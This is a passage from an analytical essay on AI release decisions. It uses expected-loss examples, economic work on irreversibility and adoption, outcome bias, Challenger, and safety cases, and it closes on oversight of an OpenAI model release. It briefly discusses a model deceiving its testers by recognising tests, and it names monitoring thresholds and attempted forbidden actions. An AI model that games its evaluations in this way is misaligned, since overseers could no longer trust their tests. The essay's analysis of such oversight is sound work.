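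With *d* at 0.15, the expected loss from testing first is about 117, and releasing now looks better. But releasing a model sooner because it deceives its testers would perversely reward the deception. The developer could instead build tests from records of real work, which the model may find harder to recognise as tests.

### Changing one assumption at a time

The next two cases keep *d* at 0.8.

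| Case | Release now | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 100 | 53.4 |
| Withdrawal prevents 80 percent of the loss | 20 | 37.4 |
| Developer's own costs, if it bears a tenth of the loss | 10 | 35.4 |

If the developer can withdraw the model fast enough to prevent 80 percent of the loss, a bad safeguard leads to a loss of only 200, and releasing now is better than waiting. The two options are equal when withdrawal prevents about 58 percent of the loss. Withdrawing published weights prevents almost none of it.

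In the last case, the developer bears all the cost of delay but only a tenth of the loss, while victims and taxpayers bear the rest. The developer is therefore correct that releasing now is much cheaper for it, although the cost to society is still 100 for releasing now and 53.4 for testing first. Testing would become cheaper for the developer only if it bore more than about 42 percent of the loss. Even if customers bore half the cost of delay, testing would cost the developer 18.7, against 10 for releasing now.

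### The value of keeping a choice open

Delaying an irreversible decision, such as whether to develop a wilderness, can be worthwhile if the decision-maker will learn more in the meantime. Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed this in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, as did the French economist Claude Henry in the same year.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains the idea with a forest that could be cleared for farmland. The owner knows what the farmland would be worth but not what the forest is worth, since it might contain valuable genetic information. If the owner preserves the forest for one period, they learn its value. If it turns out to be valuable, keeping it brings a total benefit of 320, compared with 140 from clearing it at that point. Otherwise, keeping it brings 60 and clearing it still brings 140. An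 owner who waits can therefore take the better option in either case, while one who clears the forest immediately gives up that choice.

Quasi-option value is the amount by which waiting beats the better of the two immediate commitments. In the AI example, those are releasing the model now and shelving it for good. If the loss from shelving it is more than 100, the quasi-option value of waiting to test is 46.6. This value depends on learning something during the delay, as the OECD points out, but not on risk aversion, because the calculation uses only averages.

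Waiting can also do irreversible harm, which has to count toward the total harm from each month of delay. Governments that delay climate policy, for example, avoid spending money they can't recover, but the planet keeps warming.

There is little evidence about how large quasi-option value is in practice. The OECD chapter describes a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, which found that quasi-option value justified preserving more forest but mattered much less than getting the ordinary estimates right. This suggests that a developer should first focus on estimating the likely harm.

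### Slow adoption of a risky technology

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applied this reasoning to a whole economy. In its model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one, such as generative AI, whose output grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, in which case some of the sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back.

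In their illustration, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20 percent. If one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half the sectors using the technology are then unable to stop using it. The damage in each sector ranges from one to five times its output. By their formula, the chance that a disaster is coming falls with each year that passes without one, to about 8 percent after 20 years and 3 percent after 40.

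A sector should switch once its yearly gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck. At the start, the yearly chance that a disaster strikes and traps a given sector is 20 percent × 5 percent × 50 percent, or 0.5 percent. Sectors should switch in order from safest to most dangerous. If the new technology grows at 2.6 percent a year and the old one at 2 percent, full adoption should take about 40 years.

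If the technology's abilities grow at 3.8 percent a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Even though the technology is improving, the wait is long because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage grows along with its abilities, so faster growth also makes a future disaster worse. They discount future costs and benefits by 4 percent a year, so damage growing at 3.8 percent counts for nearly as much a century from now as it does today.

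The result is very sensitive to that discount rate. If the damage would be twice a sector's output, the expected loss from adopting at the start is 2.75 times the sector's yearly output under their formula with a 4 percent rate, but about 0.58 times with a 5 percent rate. The argument for gradual adoption may well be right, but 60 years is not a reliable forecast. Acemoglu and Lensman also stress how uncertain the values are.

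They also find that firms adopt too quickly when they bear only part of the damage, which is also why the developer in the example skips its test. One remedy is a tax equal to the expected harm the firm doesn't bear. In the example, the tax would be 90 for releasing the model untested and 18 for releasing it after a test. The developer's costs would then be 100 and 53.4, the same as society's. If regulators can't set a separate tax for each sector, they can ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until it has a longer record.

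### Gans's reply

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects to Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that people learn about the danger at the same rate however few sectors adopt the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which people discover harm only through use, and discover it sooner when use is wider.

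Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but has a 30 percent chance of also causing damage of 4. The expected result in one period is 1 − 1.2, a loss of 0.2, so without learning nobody should adopt it. Now suppose that full adoption in the first period reveals whether the damage is real, and that society can then stop. Society loses 0.2 on average in the first period but has a 70 percent chance of gaining 1 in the second. The expected total is a gain of 0.5, so society should adopt AI to learn whether it is harmful, despite the expected loss in the first period.

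If adoption is irreversible, the case for trying AI is much weaker. With the same numbers, a 30 percent chance of damage is too high to justify any adoption in the first period. At 26 percent, it is best to adopt AI in slightly less than half the economy. At 20 percent, an optimist who would otherwise have adopted it everywhere should adopt it in only two-thirds of the economy and wait for the result. Gans agrees that irreversibility is a reason for caution, but in his account some early use can still be worth the risk.

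This disagreement predates AI. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, noted that the original theory assumed "independent learning", where information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. The published version, *Quasi-Option Value* (1987), found that waiting still has value under a surprising range of other assumptions about learning. But Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, showed that the reason to wait can disappear if the information can be gained only by making an irreversible commitment, using the release of genetically modified organisms as an example.

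Acemoglu and Lensman therefore disagree with Gans about whether society can learn about the danger without using the technology. They assume it can, arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses before adoption is widespread, and they leave experiments in a few sectors for future research. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* presents Gans's view that harms such as misinformation or disruption to schools are hard to measure without releasing the technology.

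Each assumption is probably right about different harms. A school can't learn from laboratory tests how AI will change its pupils' habits over several years, but testers can attack a filter or a guard force before anything dangerous is released. Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption is therefore usually closer to the truth when the question is whether a safeguard works.

A restricted release can combine the two approaches. Suppose the developer in the example gives the model to a tenth of its users for three months instead of testing it in the laboratory. This trial exposes a bad safeguard 80 percent of the time, and a bad safeguard causes a tenth of the full loss during the trial. The loss from delay falls from 30 to 27 because some users already benefit. Expected harm during the trial adds 10, and repairs and missed faults add the same 23.4 as before, for a total of 60.4.

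The laboratory test is still slightly better if it finds faults as well as the restricted release does. If it catches only 26 percent of them, the restricted release costs far less than either laboratory testing or releasing to everyone. This holds only if a tenth of the users can do about a tenth of the harm. If a single user could cause the whole loss, for example by making a pathogen, the restricted release would cost about 150, and a safer way to learn would be better.

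### When the probabilities are guesses

Nobody can look up the chance that a new safeguard is bad. A developer can at least work out how wrong its estimate would have to be to change the decision. In the original example, with *d* at 0.8, testing first stays cheaper as long as any one of these numbers changes and the others stay put:

- The chance of a bad safeguard is above about 4 percent.
- The loss is above about 418 units.
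- A month of delay costs less than about 24 units.

This is reassuring if the developer is confident that the chance lies between 5 and 20 percent. But several small errors together can reverse the result. Changing the chance to 5 percent doesn't alter the decision, and neither does changing the loss from a month of delay to 15. Making both changes gives releasing now the lower expected loss, at 50 against about 59 for waiting.

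Rare disasters are even harder to account for. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the loss from a bad safeguard would be 100,000 units instead of 1,000. The average loss from releasing now almost doubles, to 199, and about half of that comes from the rare disaster. Because the estimate for that disaster is mostly guesswork, a developer that wants to release can leave it out, and a critic can make it ten times larger.

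One alternative is to ignore probabilities and choose the option with the least bad worst case. *A Non-Bayesian Approach to Decision-Making with Irreversibilities* applies this rule to irreversible decisions under total uncertainty and gets results similar to the standard theory's, though the sizes of the effects differ. The rule works badly in the AI example because it would lead the developer to skip the test. The worst case is 1,000 if the developer releases the model now, and 1,030 if it tests first and the test misses the fault.

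## How should a decision to go ahead be judged?

Reviewers know how a release turned out, but the people who approved it could not have known, so the outcome is a poor guide to whether they decided well. For example, testing first was the better choice for the AI model with a 10 percent chance of a bad safeguard. If a developer had released it untested, nine times in ten the safeguard would have been good and nobody would have noticed the mistake.

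### Outcome bias

People let the outcome of a decision influence how they judge it, a habit psychologists call outcome bias. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, reported five experiments on it with students. In the first, 20 undergraduates rated the thinking behind 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor went ahead with a heart operation to relieve a man's pain and lengthen his life, though 8 percent of patients died from the operation. The students gave this decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the odds were the same in both versions.

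The students might have suspected that the doctor knew something more, or had operated badly. In a later experiment, Baron and Hershey told 29 students that the doctor had no other information and did not perform the operation. They counted only the ratings of students who said the outcome should not matter. Those students still rated the decisions higher when the outcome was good, and they expected the lucky doctors to be more competent in future.

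Two other experiments used gambles. In one, students thought better of a person's decision to turn down a gamble if the gamble would have lost. In the other, which was the last experiment, 111 students read about a classmate who bet on drawing a red card from each of two decks, one of unknown make-up and one ordinary. In the version that 58 of them read, the classmate started with the unknown deck and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching made more sense after a loss than after a win, because drawing a red card is evidence that the unknown deck has many red cards. Even so, of the 29 in this group who read about wins, 13 became more willing to let the classmate bet for them and one became less willing. Of the 29 who read about losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

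The bias was not universal, since students in the first experiment gave both versions of a case the same rating almost half the time. But *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated that experiment with 692 people online and found the bias again.

Baron and Hershey accept that a bad outcome can sometimes be fair evidence of what the decision-maker knew, especially if that person has a reason to hide it. The hole in the Davis-Besse reactor head was a good reason to investigate, and investigators found that the operator's employees had given the regulator false information. The hole was a much weaker reason to condemn the regulators who voted for the extension.

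Baron and Hershey also remark that governments rarely set up inquiries into decisions that turned out well. Bad decisions that turn out well by luck therefore escape scrutiny. A regulator or developer could correct this by reviewing a random sample of its approvals, including the ones that caused no trouble.

### Near misses

A near miss is a good outcome that depended on chance, and organisations easily mistake it for a success. In the first study in Dillon and Tinsley's *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (2008), students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a failure or a near miss. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and lower after a failure.

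In further studies, participants chose whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm that might wreck it. Everyone received data on failures, but one group also read about near misses in earlier storms, and that group was more willing to drive on. Dillon and Tinsley explain this by distinguishing the risk people calculate from the risk they feel. Near misses made people feel safer, even if their estimate of the odds stayed the same.

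Surviving a danger is often only weak evidence that the danger is small. If each exposure to a hazard has a one in ten chance of causing an accident, five exposures in a row will pass without an accident 59 percent of the time.

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied how people responded to threats such as a hurricane and a storm approaching an oil rig. People took more risks if they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and more precautions if they saw it as one that almost did.

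Logging near misses as failures would help OpenAI see some problems sooner. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi wants the company to count an incident as soon as a model attempts something forbidden, even if a safeguard stops it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI, left complaining that the company fixes problems only when they emerge.

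### Challenger

Repeated near misses can change what an organisation considers normal. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this happened at NASA. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped past the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets.

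Engineers had not expected hot gas to damage the space shuttle's O-rings, but they found damage after the second flight, in 1981. They calculated that a ring could lose more material than this and still seal the joint, and the joint had a second ring behind the first, so they judged the risk tolerable. When later flights came back with worse damage, they analysed and accepted that too. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, nobody had to break a rule, because each approval followed NASA's procedures and looked reasonable beside the previous one.

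The night before the launch, with temperatures forecast to be close to freezing, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised waiting because cold made the rings seal more slowly. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled them. The discussion focused on flights with damaged rings, which showed no clear link to temperature. The presidential commission that investigated the accident looked at all 24 earlier flights. All four launches at 63°F (17°C) or below had damaged rings, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F (19°C) or above.

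The main criticism of Vaughan is that her account makes the launch look too much like an honest mistake. Charles Perrow, another sociologist of accidents, thought the launch was mainly a matter of power, because managers under pressure to launch overrode engineers who saw the danger. The engineers' objections support him, since they show that the risk had not become normal to everyone. Vaughan better explains the preceding years, when engineers repeatedly signed off on the damage. NASA later accepted repeated damage from falling insulating foam until such damage led to the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003.

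Each approval can look acceptable compared with the one before it while the safety margin keeps shrinking. An assessor should therefore look at the whole series of approvals and compare the latest one with the original limit.

### The safety case

A safety case sets out what a decision depends on before anyone knows the outcome. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as "structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy" in a given context. A case contains a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument connecting the two.

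Suppose a company claims that its guards would stop thieves from taking plutonium out of a storage building. In a drill, the guards arrived 8 minutes after the alarm. In a separate test, a team with power tools needed 12 minutes to break in. The company argues that the guards would therefore arrive before thieves could break in.

A reviewer then looks for defeaters, which are facts that would undermine the case. For example, an insider might switch off the alarm, or the guards might have known when the drill would take place. If the guards knew, the drill is no longer good evidence that they are fast enough to stop a real theft, though they might still be. A surprise drill could show whether they are.

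Britain bases much of its nuclear regulation on safety cases. An operator must produce them for each stage of a plant's life, keep them up to date, and consult a nuclear safety committee. The Office for Nuclear Regulation assesses the important cases and can refuse permission for the next stage. American operators submit safety analysis reports that serve a similar purpose, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission prescribes more of what a plant must have.

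On 29 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for writing safety cases before frontier training runs. Its main recommendations were:

- Several senior managers review each case, and each can veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. They include the head of safety and the chief scientist.
- Staff hold "pre-mortems", in which they imagine that the run has gone badly and explain why.
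- The managers responsible for the run answer for the safety case in their performance reviews.
- A run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.
- Developers track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds that block further progress.

OpenAI said it was already putting the guidelines into practice, but The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use or release. So the head of safety's veto over a training run does not cover a public launch.

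On 30 November Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a similar principle for the whole industry. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before building more powerful systems, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first threshold would focus on whether a developer can reliably monitor its model. OpenAI wants to define the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's perplexity figures, and the proposal does not settle how the thresholds would be enforced, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

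### How much confidence a case can bear

In *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases* (2025), Barrett and colleagues tried to put a number on the confidence a safety case deserves, using the example of a claim that a model cannot help with serious cyberattacks. They found this hard, but the attempt helped them improve the case.

A decision to go ahead is hard to judge partly because doubts add up. If a case needs ten independent steps to be true and a reviewer is 95 percent sure of each, the reviewer should be only about 60 percent sure of the whole case. Separate lines of argument for the same claim can raise that figure, but only if they don't share a weakness.

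Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, points out that a fault may be too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear in use. He expects safety cases to help mostly by making researchers think more clearly.

A safety case, as AISI defines it, also applies only to a particular training or deployment context, so evidence about 50 vetted organisations is little help in deciding whether to release a model to everyone. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* recommends safety cases for both company policies and government regulation, but also discusses what developers and governments still have to do before relying on them.

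### An author who wants the answer to be yes

The same discussion that quotes Clymer includes the objection that safety cases encourage motivated reasoning, because they ask people to argue that something is safe. People may collect evidence that it is safe and then stop looking.

A British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, even though it had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that work on the safety case had suffered from a general assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The contractor had left about 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified. Haddon-Cave suggested calling such documents "risk cases" to remind their authors to look for risks.

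Independent review is the usual answer, but it can fail. Haddon-Cave found that the Nimrod's independent adviser had not done its job properly. A reviewer needs enough time and access to run new tests, and must not lose work for reporting bad results. It also helps to have someone argue in writing that the system is dangerous, and to make the author respond.

OpenAI's pre-mortems serve a similar purpose. Staff may still hesitate to write down a serious objection if their managers want the run to go ahead, so outsiders should write some of the pre-mortems.

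### Questions for an assessor

An assessor can use eight questions to compare decisions in both fields. The answers should be based on what people knew at the time, so they should not take into account the hole discovered later at Davis-Besse.

| Question | Davis-Besse's extension, 2001 | GPT-6 Astra's release, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What exact claim did the decision rely on? | Running until 16 February would add little risk of core damage | The safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" |
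| What result would have stopped it? | The NRC had a numerical limit for changes to a plant, but no specific guidance on when to order a shutdown | OpenAI's announcement names none |
| Who ran the test? | Nobody inspected the head. FirstEnergy supplied some of the figures, and NRC staff calculated the risk | OpenAI, with some outside testers |
| Did somebody fix the date before the finding? | Yes. FirstEnergy proposed it before the staff voted | OpenAI's announcement does not give a target date |
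| Did the standard change? | Not formally, but the plan did not explicitly meet four of the five safety principles | The framework did not change, though OpenAI conceded it needed a broader approach |
| Who bears the loss? | Largely the public, because federal law limits the operator's liability | Largely the owners of systems that attackers break into. OpenAI's announcement does not mention compensation |
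| What can the decision-maker recall? | It can shut the reactor, but cannot recover escaped radiation | It can withdraw access, but not attack code that users already have |
| Who must close each deferred item, by when, and what happens otherwise? | FirstEnergy had to shut down by 16 February and inspect. The NRC could still order a shutdown | OpenAI's announcement gives no names, deadlines or consequences |

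The claim about Davis-Besse was precise enough to check, but it was too narrow because it covered nozzles breaking off and left out corrosion of the head. OpenAI's claim covers every kind of severe harm within the framework's scope, but it's so vague that hardly any test result would contradict it.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release and that it was carrying out a new wave of attacks on them. It did not explain what would happen if these attacks succeeded. OpenAI had already delayed parts of Astra's development and release, so it may well have been willing to do so again, but outsiders could not tell what would make it wait. A stated maximum success rate for each kind of attack would have been useful to them.

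At the time, OpenAI was also still reporting two newly discovered software flaws to the software's maintainers and developing a shared jailbreak rating with other companies. Neither task necessarily had to delay the release, but each should have had a deadline and a named person responsible for it. This was especially important for the flaws, because attackers might also find them.

The Davis-Besse extension handled deferred items better than OpenAI's release did, because the shutdown had a date and the NRC had the power to enforce it. OpenAI was better at explaining its decision, since it published its main reasons two days before the release, while the NRC took a year to write down its own.

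An assessor should generally count missing answers against the decision-maker, who could have supplied them in a few sentences at the time. Otherwise an organisation could protect itself by writing down as little as possible. But missing answers don't prove that a decision was bad. OpenAI may have set limits that it didn't publish, and secrecy about some cyber tests is reasonable.

### Who can look, and who can stop it

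Even the right questions are of limited use to a reviewer who can't get the documents or stop a release.

| Reviewer | Access | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| NRC's inspector general | Agency records and staff, and can subpoena documents | None |
| GAO | Federal agencies' records | None. Agencies can reject its recommendations |
| Courts | Evidence that the parties file or that a judge orders them to produce | Can block a licence or activity if somebody brings a successful case |
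| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Internal test results and safeguard reports | None. It makes recommendations to OpenAI's leaders |
| OpenAI's outside assessors | Whatever their agreements allow | None |

The inspector general and GAO could not have stopped the Davis-Besse extension, and they reported after it had ended. But they could obtain the draft order and reconstruct the staff's votes, so outsiders could see how the NRC reached its decision. They also work alongside a regulator that can shut down a reactor, while AI developers' outside assessors have no such regulator to support them.

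Outside assessors can examine a model earlier than a government auditor usually examines a reactor decision, but the developer negotiates what they can see. Transluce, one of OpenAI's four outside assessors, has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It will see safety case documents but cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two organisations plan a longer study in early 2027 that would include how test results affect release decisions. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, but its first assessment covers a single training run.

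According to thezvi, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Such a check would be close to what the inspector general did at the NRC, and it would be one of the most useful jobs an outsider could do at OpenAI. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher who recently left the company, said assessors were still negotiating for small improvements in access during his last week, although Altman had already promised them employee-like access.

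Courts are independent and can block a decision to go ahead, but they act only when somebody sues, and they usually defer to nuclear regulators on technical predictions. An AI developer that judges its own model has no claim to that deference, because it is not a government agency. In September 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until OpenAI had safeguards approved by a third party. thezvi was unsure whether the case had merit and noted that some people doubted it on free speech grounds. A judge who granted the request would have to decide who was qualified to approve the safeguards and what standard to use, questions Congress has not settled.
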